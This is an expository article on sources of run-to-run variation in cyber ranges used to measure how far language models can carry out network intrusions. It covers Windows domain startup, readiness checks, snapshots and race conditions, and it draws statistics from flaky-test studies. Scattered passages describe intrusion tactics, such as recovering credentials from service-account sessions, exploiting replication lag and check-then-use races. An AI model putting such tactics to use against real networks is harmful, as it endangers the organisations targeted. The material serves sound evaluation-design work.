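# Environment-side sources of nondeterminism in emulated enterprise networks

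## What varies between runs of the same range

An emulated enterprise network is a group of virtual machines or containers that imitates a company's computer network closely enough for real attacks to work against it. The machines run ordinary operating systems and services, and their isolation keeps attacks from spreading to anyone else. Security people call this a cyber range, or just a range. Ranges have long served to train human defenders, and AI evaluators now also use them to measure how far a language model can carry an intrusion by itself. A run is one attempt by one attacker on a fresh copy of the range.

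Runs of the same range differ partly because the attacker is a language model, which chooses its words with some randomness. They also differ because services start in a different order, clocks jump, packets arrive late, and a generator produces new passwords. Environment-side nondeterminism is this second kind of variation, which comes from the range and would remain if the attacker's actions were identical.

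### The network and the run

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, describe a range of 37 virtual machines on Crate, a platform maintained by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The comparable research networks they reviewed all had fewer than ten machines. The range imitates an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and keeps records of costs and salaries. A firewall joins four subnets, including one each for employ workstations, servers and monitoring. Most of the machines run Windows and the rest run Linux. Simulated users (programs that behave like employees) exchange mail, open files and use internal web pages on a schedule, and a simulated administrator occasionally connects to a machine to do some work.

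A Windows network of this kind depends on a few central services. The domain controller is the server that stores the network's accounts and checks logins. The Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP) assigns each machine a temporary network address when it joins. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. The services also rely on one another. A workstation normally uses DNS to find the domain controller, so a slow DNS response can look like a failed login to a user or an intruder. Monitoring software collects the machines' event logs in one place and raises alerts when an event matches a rule.

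The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous capabilities, builds its ranges in a similar way. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that its engineers run the whole network inside a hypervisor, software that lets one physical computer host many virtual ones. They chose this over a few linked containers because containers handle Windows and realistic monitoring badly. The hypervisor also gives them close control over the network, but the virtual machines in such a design still share one computer's processors and disks.

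To start a run, either scripts deploy the network from a written description or the operators restore a snapshot, which is a saved state of a virtual machine. Nyberg and colleagues restored a snapshot before each run and then waited half an hour for the system to settle. The attacker began with control of one machine (AISI's ranges also assume initial access) and had two hours, roughly the time their automated attacker needed when unopposed. They scored each run from a log, kept outside the network, of the attacker's successes and failures.

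That half-hour wait shows that a network restored from an identical snapshot is still busy when it comes back. Configuration files don't fix the startup timing either. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, an open-source package for building such tests, uses one file for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure. These files can specify which machines exist, but not exactly when each one becomes usable.

### One command, two answers

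Suppose that a language model acting as the attacker uses an employee's account at its fourteenth step to ask a file server for its list of shared folders. In one run the server returns the list, but in another it refuses the same request at the same step because the domain controller is still starting and can't confirm the login. The model may well decide that the account is worthless and spend the next hour elsewhere, after which the two runs have little in common. Anyone who sees only the final scores will attribute the difference to an inconsistent model.

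Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a compact notation for the distinction. At round $r$ the agent takes an action $A_r$ and receives an observation

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r),$$

where $E_r$ is the state of the environment at that moment: files, clocks, databases, services. A seed for the model's random number generator can help to reproduce $A_r$. It does nothing for $E_r$.

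*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a nondeterministic environment as one where an identical state and action can lead to different next states. By that definition, the file server's refusal was not random, since the state differed and the tester did not see the difference. The survey also applies the term to environments whose transitions are too hard to model, and a range with dozens of operating systems surely qualifies. In practice, a hidden state may be recoverable. A tester who knows that the domain controller was late can make the file server wait for it next time, whereas nobody can practically replay the exact delay of every packet.

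Holding either the agent or the environment fixed is one way to find out how much of the variation between runs comes from each. Yagubyan (2026) fixed the environment in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by using ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference among 1,140 recorded attempts came from the models. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the inputs they passed to those tools varied more (0.69). To fix the agent instead, one can run a scripted attacker, a program without a language model, in the range. Nyberg and colleagues ran such a program alone in their network for a number of episodes, though theirs also makes some random choices.

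Most evaluations do not separate variation caused by the environment from variation caused by the model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that success rates varied even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always take its most probable next word. They name both the model-serving software and the environment as causes but do not estimate how much each contributes. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, attribute about 54% of the variance in their scores on scientific tasks to repeating the same configuration, without separating out the environment's share. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list latency, rate limits and unstable responses as environmental causes of variation, and their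 table marks these causes as not quantified by benchmarks.

The missing split has a simple form. Let $Y$ be the score of a run and $W$ everything that the range leaves to chance: start order, delays, passwords and so on. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W]).$$

The first term is the average spread in scores that remains when the range behaves the same way in every run. The second is how much the attacker's expected score varies with the range's behavior, which is the environment's own contribution. To estimate it, a tester must be able to hold $W$ fixed for several runs, then do the same with another value of $W$. Even a tester who wants to keep the variation therefore needs control over the range to measure it.

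### Order, time, value and load

The sources of variation fall into four kinds, according to what a tester would have to hold still.

The order of events can vary between runs. For example, a file server may start before its domain controller, or two machines may request addresses at the same moment and each receive the other's usual one. Engineers call a situation a race condition when its outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

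Some events happen in every run, but at different times relative to the attacker's actions. If an administrator logs in to a workstation at 10:00, an intruder who arrives at 9:55 finds the machine in a different state from one who arrives at 10:05. Timing also affects the defenders. Nyberg and colleagues saw alerts arrive about machines that their defending program had already disabled, partly because event reporting lagged.

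Values are the passwords, keys, machine names and addresses that a range generates when someone builds it. One password can take much longer to guess than another from the same generator. Even addresses can matter, because an attacker that tries them from lowest to highest will reach some machines sooner than others.

Load here means how fast the hardware responds, and much of its effect comes through the other sources of variation. A busy disk can delay a service, which changes the start order, or delay a scheduled job until it is too late to affect the run. Load can also determine results directly, when a command runs out of time or memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points on a coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources.

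A simulator replaces the machines with a mathematical model, which avoids nearly all of this variation. But *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, argues against relying on simulators because simulated actions happen exactly as specified, while in real networks observations are incomplete and actions sometimes fail. By that argument, some of the variation is the reason for building a range.

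### Small effects over a long attack

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. If the range has a 99% chance of behaving as designed at each step, independently of the others, the chance that it does so at all 32 is $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%. A fault rate too low to notice in a single step would therefore affect more than a quarter of all runs. At 99.5% per step, the chance of a run without faults rises to about 85%.

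That calculation assumes that faults are independent, which is probably false. One slow domain controller affects every login in the run, and one overloaded host affects everything. With the same 99% reliability per step, a range would get through all 32 steps in 99% of runs if the faults always struck together, and in 68% if they never coincided. The figure for independent faults is therefore near the low end. Shared causes concentrate faults in a few bad runs, which raises the average success rate but makes small samples less reliable, since runs made on the same evening can share the same bad host. Anthropic noticed that pass rates on coding tests seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure the effect formally, and it suggests spreading runs over several days.

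The calculation also overstates the effect of some departures by treating all of them as fatal. An attacker can retry a refused login a minute later, and some departures even help it, as when the monitoring starts late. But an early departure can do more damage than its share of the 32 steps suggests. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length, and that small early differences could grow into different strategies and opposite results.

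Given this variation, the samples are small. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%. Distinguishing a model that finishes 30% of the time from one that finishes 50% of the time would take roughly 93 runs of each, by the usual formula (5% significance, 80% power). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses even fewer runs, five per model for the same range. It also reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges from start to finish, so the April result is no longer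 the best.

We cannot tell from the 3 in 10 figure how much of the spread came from the range; it could be almost none. But if the 72% figure were right and every departure made the run fail, even a flawless attacker would fail nearly three runs in ten because of the range alone.

The spread between runs may well widen as ranges add active defenders. AISI's range had none, but the institute plans to test models against defended ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ranges in which a second language model defends the network, and the defences differed from run to run. For the attacker, that model's random choices are part of the environment, just as a late DNS answer is.

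### Three levels of control

A tester can fix a source of variation, seed it, or leave it free and log it. Fixing and seeding are both forms of pinning. A fixed value, such as a password that the designers wrote into the range, is the same in every run. A seeded value differs between runs, but a generator produces it from a recorded seed, so the tester can reproduce it. When a quantity is left free, each run's log records what happened.

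Fixing a value is the simplest method and the narrowest, since a hundred runs with one password test only that password. Seeding the random draws keeps the variety and allows a fair comparison, because two models can be tested on the same ten draws. *Bounty Hunter* (2025), a paper on automated attackers, calls for its kind of attack sequence to be repeatable in this way so that researchers can compare defences.

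 An identical attack sequence still does not guarantee an identical run, as the file server showed.

Seeding can make runs of a simulator repeatable. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a simulated contest in network defence. With the defender's random choices seeded, a short test gave the same score, −194, to the last printed digit on two machines with different processors. The same command gave −154 with the original script, which left one random number generator unseeded. A seed reproduces only the output of a generator, though in a simulator that can account for all the randomness. In a range, no seed controls the disk, the network card or the host's other tenants, and a log of their behaviour is often the best that a tester can get. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, the logs hold enough detail to trace each difference between runs to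 the model or to the environment afterwards.

Pinning more of the environment does not always improve the test. A real company's network never starts the same way twice, and part of an intruder's skill is coping with that, such as by waiting for the administrator to log in or working out whether a refusal is final. Replacing one random password with another of equal strength probably doesn't affect the test, but fixing the administrator's login to the moment the attacker arrives removes the wait. The decision to fix a source of variation should therefore be made separately for each source, based on what fixing it would remove from the intrusion.

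## Service startup order and readiness

Startup is the earliest source of variation in a run. A machine can respond on the network for many minutes before its services work. In a Windows network, the machine whose services start late can be the domain controller, which all the other machines depend on.

### The domain controller and its DNS service

A small Windows domain, which is a group of machines that share one set of accounts, might have one or two domain controllers that also run DNS. Its members are a few file and application servers and some workstations. The controller stores the accounts in a database, Active Directory, and usually the DNS records too, so DNS has to wait for the directory. But if the directory lists other controllers, it first tries to copy their latest changes, and it needs DNS to find their addresses.

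Microsoft's *Troubleshoot DNS Event ID 4013* describes what happens when two domain controllers that use each other for DNS restart together. Their DNS stops responding for 15 to 25 minutes, mostly because of timeouts. With a working DNS server, the directory finds its partner in two queries, which are answered almost at once. Without one, it sends ten queries and waits about 12 seconds for each, or two minutes for every partition (section) of the directory. Most controllers hold at least five partitions, so they wait ten minutes or more. Microsoft gives a total of over 14 minutes because it counts 170 seconds per partition, but it doesn't explain the extra 50 seconds.

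A single domain controller can have the same problem if its directory still lists replication partners that are missing. Microsoft names booting on an isolated network as one cause, and ranges are isolated by design, so copying one controller from a larger network into a range probably recreates the problem. Deleting the stale entries fixes it. A setting can also skip the initial synchronization. Microsoft advises against using it except in emergencies, but that advice matters less for a network that exists for two hours.

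These tests date from 2010 and the article covers Windows Server 2012 R2, so delays may differ on newer servers. The missing partner is one cause of delay, but Microsoft's *DNS Slow to Start?* traces most of a five-minute delay to the queries that fetch the DNS records from the directory.

### When a member boots first

A workstation that boots while the controller is still waiting continues without it. Netlogon, the Windows service that locates a controller, fails to find one and logs the failure. Group Policy, which delivers a domain's settings to its members, then fails too. Microsoft's *Windows 7 Clients intermittently fail to apply group policy at startup* describes this as a race between the network connection, the search for a controller and policy processing. In the log it includes, the two failures are two seconds apart.

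A domain member that cannot find a domain controller at startup usually succeeds on a later attempt, but the retries are delayed. According to Microsoft's *Netlogon event ID 5719 or Group Policy event 1129 is logged*, Netlogon treats the controllers as offline for 45 seconds after a failed search. Group Policy waits one minute after the network becomes available. A login can therefore fail on a member even though the controller has been ready for half a minute. Startup scripts may not run until the next boot. A slow DHCP server can cause the same problems even when the controller is healthy.

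Unless an administrator sets how long a member waits for the network at startup, Windows calculates the wait from earlier startups. One of Microsoft's example logs shows an average of 388 (apparently milliseconds) and a wait of twice that, with a cap of 30 seconds. An image that has only booted on a fast, idle host could therefore have a very short wait when it runs on a crowded one. Only some copies of that image will find the network in time, even though they all have the same startup history.

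Workstations are more likely than servers to proceed before the domain controller is ready. According to Microsoft's *Logon Optimization*, Windows Vista applies policy in parallel with startup and sign-in, while Windows Server 2008 makes the user wait until policy has been applied. Microsoft calls the workstation behavior fast logon and explains it for Windows XP through 8.1 in *Understand the Effect of Fast Logon Optimization and Fast Startup*. A user who has signed in on the machine before can sign in again without the controller, because Windows checks the password against a cached record, but a new user has no cached record and must wait.

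On a fresh image, a simulated user's first sign-in needs the domain controller, so a script that signs users in as soon as the machine boots may fail if the controller is not yet reachable. A post on Microsoft's developer blog describes a similar case in which automatic sign-in tries to check a password with the controller before the wireless card has found its base station. If the designers sign each user in once before saving the image, later sign-ins succeed, but an intruder who takes over the workstation may then find a cached record and no live session with the controller.

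When policy arrives late, Windows can still apply some of it, such as changes to a machine's local group membership, in the background while the user works. It installs software, redirects folders and connects network drives only at a startup or sign-in where it processes policy before letting the user continue, since a program might otherwise vanish while somebody is using it. With fast logon, these changes can take two restarts or two sign-ins. If the designers add a network drive to the policy after preparing the image, and the simulated user signs in once per run, the drive and any attack path that uses it may never appear.

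According to Microsoft, an administrator can turn off fast logon by enabling the policy "Always wait for the network at computer startup and logon". A separate setting limits how long Windows waits at startup. Microsoft suggests a generous limit because Windows checks the connection every two seconds and continues as soon as it has one. Even with a network connection, the domain controller may not be ready to check passwords.

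On Windows 8 and 8.1, the ordinary shutdown command saves part of the system's state to disk instead of closing everything, and startup policy may not apply when the machine next starts. A restart closes everything. A script that shuts workstations down and powers them on again can therefore produce a different network from one that restarts them.

### Services that start late on purpose

Each Windows machine also starts its services in its own order. Microsoft's *automatically starting services* lists what determines this order: the order of the service groups, the order within each group, and the dependencies that each service declares. These dependencies are limited to services on the same machine. For example, a web service on an application server can declare that it needs the local database, but it has no comparable way to declare that it needs a domain controller on another machine.

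Windows delays some services by design to make the boot feel faster. It starts them one at a time after the others, at the lowest priority. Microsoft's *2.2.33 SERVICE_DELAYED_AUTO_START_INFO*, part of a protocol specification, puts the delay at approximately two minutes. According to Microsoft's programming documentation, the start time is not guaranteed, and a call to such a service fails if it comes too early. A program can also start the service on demand, so the service may start earlier in runs where something needs it.

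By default, Windows reports a successful boot once the first user has logged on, even though that user may have logged on with a cached password before many delayed services had started. An administrator can supply a program that tests the system before Windows reports success, and range builders can use it to run their own readiness checks.

### Linux services and containers

Most Linux distributions start their services with systemd, which runs as much of the boot in parallel as it can. Its configuration specifies ordering and requirements separately. If service B is ordered after service A, B starts after A in any boot that includes both, but starting B doesn't bring in A. A requirement does bring in A, but without an ordering systemd starts both services at the same time, which creates a race.

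Even with both settings, when A counts as started depends on its service type. systemd counts the simplest type as started as soon as it has launched the process. Other types send a signal when they are ready, if their programmers wrote them to do so. A database that takes ten seconds to open its files may therefore look the same to systemd as one that is already serving queries.

Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers from one file, has the same gap. By default, a container that depends on another waits only until the other is running. The designer can instead make it wait until the other is healthy, which means that a test command Docker runs repeatedly inside that other container has passed. Compose applies this order only when it brings the group up. If a database crashes later and Docker restarts it, the application that depends on it keeps running and has to handle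 the outage itself.

Suppose an application and its database start together. The application makes its first connection after $c$ seconds and the database needs $d$ seconds to get ready, so the connection succeeds only if $c > d$. If $c$ is always 8 and $d$ is uniformly distributed between 6 and 10, the first connection fails in half of all runs. An application that retries will hide the failure, while one that exits on the first error will be missing from half the runs.

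### What the attacker finds

The most visible effect of startup delays is that a service's port may still be closed when an attacker first scans the network. Attackers usually begin with this scan to see which services respond, and a language model can finish it within a minute or two. If the model scans again later, it loses a little time. If it relies on the first scan for the rest of the run, it misses the server. Human trainees in the same range are less likely to notice the problem because they take longer to start.

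Login paths can also become available late. In many ranges, an employee's account has administrator rights on another machine, and the attack depends on discovering this. If Group Policy grants those rights, the account lacks them until that machine applies the policy. A model that tests the account before then may dismiss it, as in the file-server example.

The least visible case involves service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. When a service runs under a domain account, Windows logs that account in as the service starts, and an intruder who has taken over the server can often recover a credential from the session. If the login fails because no domain controller is available, the service doesn't start and there is no session. Unless something starts the service again, the credential is absent for the rest of the run, even if the controller recovers and every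 port on the server is open. If that credential was the only way into the next subnet, no intruder can finish the attack.

### Ordering and readiness checks

The simplest control is to boot the controller first, then its DNS, the member servers and the workstations. If there are two controllers, the second should wait until the first answers DNS queries, in line with Microsoft's advice to stagger DNS server restarts. Using a deployment script to set the order reduces realism only slightly, since it affects only the first boot. The emulation loses the disorder that follows a power cut or mass restart, when a real intruder might find machines running on cached logins. The policy that makes members wait for the network reduces realism more, because it also changes every later boot, including any that the attacker causes.

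A startup order depends on a reliable check that each machine is ready before the next one starts. For a domain controller, a useful check is to log in with a test account from a domain member, since this tests DNS, the directory and the network path together. The login leaves traces, such as log entries and perhaps a cached password record on the member, so the test account should have no rights that an intruder could use.

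*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much such checks miss. Its system automatically builds ranges by joining containers, each with one known vulnerability, into a chain of three machines. It deploys each range and checks that routing, services and stored files are in place. The paper's example configuration counts a service as ready when its network port is open. An AI agent with written instructions for each vulnerability then tries the whole attack.

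In a sample of 200 ranges, 190 passed the environment checks. The agent completed the attack on 89 of these at the first attempt, and on 120 in total after retries in which a second agent diagnosed what had gone wrong. With the environment checks alone, the system would have accepted 70 ranges on which the agent never completed the attack.

The paper attributes 77 of the 101 first-attempt failures to the attacking agent and the other 24 to conflicts between components, so neither the 101 nor those 70 should be taken as a count of broken ranges. Guided retries recovered 31 of the 77. An extra 100 turns without guidance recovered 14, which suggests that some of the attacks were merely unfinished. The extra turns also gave slow services more time to start, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A different model completed 12 of the 150 ranges it retried after the first model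 had rejected them.

Jiang and colleagues count something as a conflict only if it is reproducible, so the 24 conflicts don't show that ranges vary from run to run. For example, an attack that needs a network route the range doesn't provide will fail every time. Their results do show that passing an environment check can be weak evidence that an attack will work. When the system joined components at random, 88.5% of the ranges passed the environment checks but only 4% proved attackable. With careful matching, 95% passed and 60% proved attackable.

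Running a complete attack is a much stronger test of readiness than checking for an open port, and AISI encourages evaluators to do this to verify that a task is solvable. But one success shows only that the range worked on that boot. All of Jiang and colleagues' ranges run in Linux containers, so their results are also not direct evidence about domain controllers.

Readiness checks remove most of the attacker's reasons to retry a refused request. If every service works before the attacker starts, a refusal is nearly always final, at least until something fails during the run.

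### Sorting range failures from agent failures

Some faults get past every check, so evaluators also need a rule for runs that go wrong. Jiang and colleagues rerun an attempt if deployment, setup or readiness fails, and they don't count it as a failure by the agent. They do count a failure if the agent runs out of turns or stops early. While collecting records of attacks on their finished ranges, they removed 73 of 5,740 records (1.3%) because of deployment or runtime failures.

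That percentage is slightly too low. The 5,740 records include 1,148 successful attacks from the construction stage, none of which the authors removed, so all 73 failures came from the other 4,592 attempts, a rate of 1.6%. This rate still includes only failures that interrupted a run. If a late service refuses one login and the agent gives up on that account, the record is complete and stays in the collection as an ordinary failed attack.

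*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses two programs to run each attempt. The first gives the attempt its own copy of the target network, monitors whether the targets are ready, shows the agent the entry points, and cleans up afterwards. The paper doesn't specify the readiness test. The second runs the agent and records how the attempt ended, for example in success, a timeout, an authentication failure or an exhausted step budget, so that evaluators can separate the agent's failures from infrastructure failures.

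How a run ended is only a rough guide to why. An agent can exhaust its budget by spending its last hundred steps on a dead service or on a bad idea. To tell these cases apart, the tester would need a log of each service's state during the run to compare with the agent's requests. Such a log would also help explain the large differences that Liu and colleagues found between repeated attempts by the same agent on the same range. They treat these differences as a sign of unreliable agents, which is probably mostly right, but their experiment didn't measure how much the range contributed.

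### Settling periods and snapshots

After the checks pass, the operators can wait for the network to settle. This allows time for processes the checks don't cover, such as delayed services, second attempts to find a controller, and policy applied in the background. The half-hour wait in the Swedish experiment would cover even the 25-minute DNS delay, but not the regular policy refresh, which happens about every 90 minutes, or settings that need another sign-in. Waiting doesn't replace the checks, because a service that has failed permanently will still be down afterward.

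Waiting for services to become ready removes startup traffic from the run. Machines that can't find their domain controller keep sending requests for it, and an intruder who is already listening can learn names from those requests or sometimes answer in the controller's place. Most real intruders arrive long after the morning's startup, so omitting this traffic loses little realism for an ordinary office network.

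Restoring a snapshot taken after boot is the most effective way to avoid startup races. If the snapshot includes memory as well as disks, the services are already running and the users are still signed in when operators restore it. If it includes only disks, every machine boots again and the races return. Operators should save all the machines at about the same time, because each domain member changes its own domain password every 30 days by default, and a member saved before a change may be unable to authenticate to a controller saved after it. Restoring memory also makes the clocks jump.

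A memory snapshot preserves only one particular boot. If a service account failed to log in during that boot, its session will be missing from every run, and repeated runs will give consistent results even though the network is broken. Testers can guard against this by saving snapshots of several boots, checking each with a complete attack, and recording which one a run used. Using several snapshots also preserves some of the natural variety in who is signed in and which credentials are in memory.

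Runs that start from a snapshot or after a settling period tend not to include a reboot, which some intrusions need. An intruder may plant a program that starts with the machine and wait for the next restart. In a two-hour run that begins after boot, this fails unless something restarts the machine. An intruder may also cause a restart to make a changed setting take effect, but that brings back all the startup races in the middle of the run. If the machine is a domain controller, logins elsewhere may fail even before it goes down, as Microsoft's *Domain members fail authentication when domain controller is shut down* describes.

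Restarts can instead be part of the design. Liu and colleagues periodically restart some of their hosts to test whether an agent can keep its access, for example through a connection it can re-establish. A range that does this could also start every run from a snapshot of a working network and reboot hosts later at recorded times. The order in which services return after each reboot would still vary, so the tester would have to log it.

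## Race conditions, network latency and host load

Race conditions can occur at startup, such as when a workstation boots before its domain controller, and afterward for as long as the attacker and the range are both active. Network delay and host load matter largely because they change the timing of one of the two competing events.

### How often the attacker arrives too early

Let $X$ be the time at which something happens in the range and $Y$ the time at which the attacker does something that depends on it. If the two times are independent, the range event comes first with probability

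$$P(X < Y) = \int F_X(y)\, f_Y(y)\, dy,$$

where $F_X(y)$ is the probability that the range event has happened by time $y$, and $f_Y$ is the probability density of the attacker's time.

Suppose a service becomes ready at a uniformly random time between 20 and 60 seconds after boot, and the attacker's first scan reaches it at a uniformly random time between 30 and 50 seconds. A scan at 30 seconds finds the service in a quarter of runs, and a scan at 50 seconds finds it in three quarters. The chance rises linearly between those times, so the first scan finds the service in half of all runs.

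A model that scans ten seconds sooner, between 20 and 40 seconds, finds the service in only a quarter of runs, so a comparison would favor a slower model. An overloaded host can lower the success rate just as much. If the service takes anywhere from 20 to 100 seconds to become ready, the original scan also succeeds in a quarter of runs.

Making the service's startup more regular doesn't necessarily make the scan's result more repeatable. If the service is ready at exactly 40 seconds in every run, the scan still finds it in only half of them, because the attacker's timing varies. Averaged over all the readiness times a tester might choose, using a fixed time removes two thirds of the variance in whether the scan finds the service, but choosing 40 seconds removes none. The tester can end the race by separating the distributions of readiness and scan times, either by setting readiness at 25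 seconds or by holding the attacker back for a full minute.

The formula assumes independence, but host load can violate that assumption. If the attacker's tools run on the same host as the range, a busy host delays both the service and the scan, and the delays partly cancel. The model's inference time stays the same, because the model usually runs elsewhere.

### Races in an enterprise network

In a network with two or more domain controllers, a change on one takes time to reach the others, and until it does, a login can succeed or fail depending on which controller checks it. Microsoft's *How to Modify the Default Intra-Site Domain Controller Replication Interval* gives the default timing for controllers at one site, usually a single well-connected location. A controller waits 15 seconds after a change before notifying its first partner, then three seconds before notifying each additional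 partner. According to Microsoft's *Replication within a site*, Windows arranges the controllers in a ring, with shortcuts where needed so that no change travels more than three hops. If every hop adds the full 15 seconds, the last controller is about 45 seconds behind, plus transfer time.

Suppose a model acting as an intruder adds an account to a privileged group on one domain controller, then logs in to a server that may query either that controller or a second one. The first controller notifies the second of the change after 15 seconds. If the model takes between 5 and 25 seconds to produce its next action, it logs in before the notification half the time. In half of those runs, the server queries the second controller, which still has the old data, so the login lacks the new rights in about a quarter of all runs. A slower human intruder would rarely encounter this race.

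Microsoft lists account lockouts, changes to the password policy and a few other critical updates as urgent, so controllers send them without the 15-second wait. Password changes go to one controller in each domain, the PDC emulator, ahead of the normal schedule. Microsoft's *6.1.5.4 PDC Emulator FSMO Role*, part of a protocol specification, explains that a controller about to refuse a password forwards the login to the PDC emulator, which checks it against the newest password. A new password therefore works almost at once. The old one may also keep working for a short time, because a controller with outdated data accepts it without forwarding the login. This matters in a defended range, where a defender may reset a stolen password while the intruder is still using it.

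The fast route can also fail if a network fault stops the message to the PDC emulator. The change then spreads by normal replication. Microsoft notes that Windows logs no error in this case, so a tester who reads the logs would find nothing to explain the refused login.

Replication between sites is far slower. Microsoft's *Determining the Interval* gives a default interval of 180 minutes and a minimum of 15, and includes an example with five cities where a change could take 31 hours to cross three links. (The same guide allows 15 minutes for replication within a site, much longer than the 45 seconds above, probably because the figure dates from Windows 2000, which waited five minutes at each hop.) If a two-hour run starts at a random point in a 180-minute cycle, a change made at the start reaches the other site before the run ends in two thirds of runs, and a change made an hour in does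 so in one third. Real intruders who stay for days would always see the change arrive. A range that starts from a memory snapshot may resume the cycle at the same point each time, so a change made at a given time in the run would arrive in every run or in none.

A different kind of race occurs when a program checks a file before using it. A privileged program may confirm who owns a file and open it a moment later. If an attacker replaces the file in between, the program opens something it never checked. This interval is often tiny. If it makes up a thousandth of the program's cycle and each attempt falls at a random moment, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is 63% after a thousand attempts and 95% after three thousand. Load on the host can sometimes make the attack more likely to succeed, because a busy host may pause the program between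 the check and the open.

Race conditions can also occur between an attacker's own processes. Suppose an account locks after five wrong passwords. One attacking process tries three passwords, the last of which is correct, while a second process tries three wrong ones. If the correct password arrives last, the five wrong ones have already locked the account, and the server refuses the login. If every interleaving of the two processes is equally likely, this happens in half of all runs, even though each process always sends the same passwords in the same order. Agents that split their work among several processes are likely to encounter more such races.

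### What flaky software tests show

Software engineers have the same problem with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri et al., 2014) was the first extensive study of their causes. It covered 201 changes that probably fixed a flaky test in 51 Apache Software Foundation projects, and the researchers could classify 161 of these changes. In 74 of the 161 (46%, though the paper prints 45%), the test started an operation that takes time, such as launching a server, and didn't wait properly for the result. Another 20% came from concurrency (threads interfering with one another), 12% from the order in which the tests ran, and 6% (ten cases) from the network.

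One of their examples closely resembles a range whose services start late. A test for HBase, a database, started a server, slept for two seconds and then continued as if the server had responded, even though on a slow machine it had not. The developers replaced the sleep with a wait that ends when the server responds or after 180 seconds.

Developers used both remedies in the other projects too. Of the 42 fixes that waited for a condition, 23 removed the flakiness completely, and most of the rest still had a time limit that could expire. None of the 20 fixes that added or lengthened a sleep removed it completely. This is good evidence for using readiness checks instead of fixed settling periods.

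Later studies generally agree that concurrency is a common cause of flaky tests, but their findings on missing waits differ. In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Eck and colleagues (2019) asked Mozilla developers to classify 200 flaky tests they had fixed, and again found that concurrency and missing waits were the most common causes. The table compares Luo and colleagues' figures with those from *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) and from *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026), a study of SAP's HANA database.

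| Study | Cases | Missing or poor wait | Concurrency | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 161 | 46% | 20% | 6% |
| *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* | 53 | 34% | 25% | 9% |
| Berndt and colleagues | 559 | 9% | 23% | under 1% |

The figure for waiting at SAP is low partly because Berndt and colleagues count timeouts separately, at 16%. Three language models assigned the labels by vote and agreed only moderately well with human readers. The paper's total for missing waits is 52 reports, but its parts add up to 45, so the true share may be 8%.

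Range builders could easily reproduce the cause of the timeouts. Until early 2024, SAP's developers gave each system test (a test that talks to a running database) its own time limit, close to its average running time. Timeouts made up 18% of the reports for system tests and 7% for the smaller unit tests. After SAP changed the limits, the two shares became similar. A limit equal to the median duration would stop half of all attempts. An attacking agent's commands face the same risk when the software that runs the agent stops each command after a fixed number of seconds.

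All of these studies count flaky tests that somebody fixed, and developers may not fix each kind at the same rate. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) raises this objection and cites the one study that instead found flaky tests by rerunning them, in which networking and randomness were the most common causes. The 6% attributed to the network may therefore reflect what developers can fix more than how often network problems occur. Test suites also use the network much less than an intrusion does, and nobody appears to have made a comparable count for cyber ranges.

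Luo and colleagues also found that 24% of the fixes changed the product and not only the test, and nearly all of these repaired a real bug. A race condition in a range may likewise be a real flaw in Windows or in a server program that real networks also run, in which case removing it would make the range more consistent but less accurate.

### Delay, jitter, loss and reordering

Latency is the time a packet takes to arrive, and jitter is the variation in latency from one packet to the next. Packets can also be lost or arrive out of order. When all the virtual machines run on one host, packets between them mostly move through memory, so latency is a small fraction of a millisecond and loss is rare unless a buffer overflows. Designers who want a more realistic link have to add latency, jitter, loss and reordering themselves.

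Emulated networks on Linux usually reproduce link conditions with netem, a network emulator in the kernel. It delays each packet leaving a network interface by a chosen time. To add jitter, it draws each delay from a distribution around that time, and it can correlate successive delays, as happens on a real link. It can drop packets independently with a fixed probability, or switch between a good state and a bad one so that losses come in bursts. It can also duplicate or corrupt packets and limit the speed of the link.

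Since netem normally acts on outgoing packets, a 10-millisecond delay at one end of a link adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip, and the same setting at both ends adds 20. The effect on an application depends on how many round trips it makes. A file operation that makes 40 round trips takes 20 milliseconds if each one takes half a millisecond, and two seconds if each takes 50 milliseconds. With the longer round trip, a command that worked on the office network may time out.

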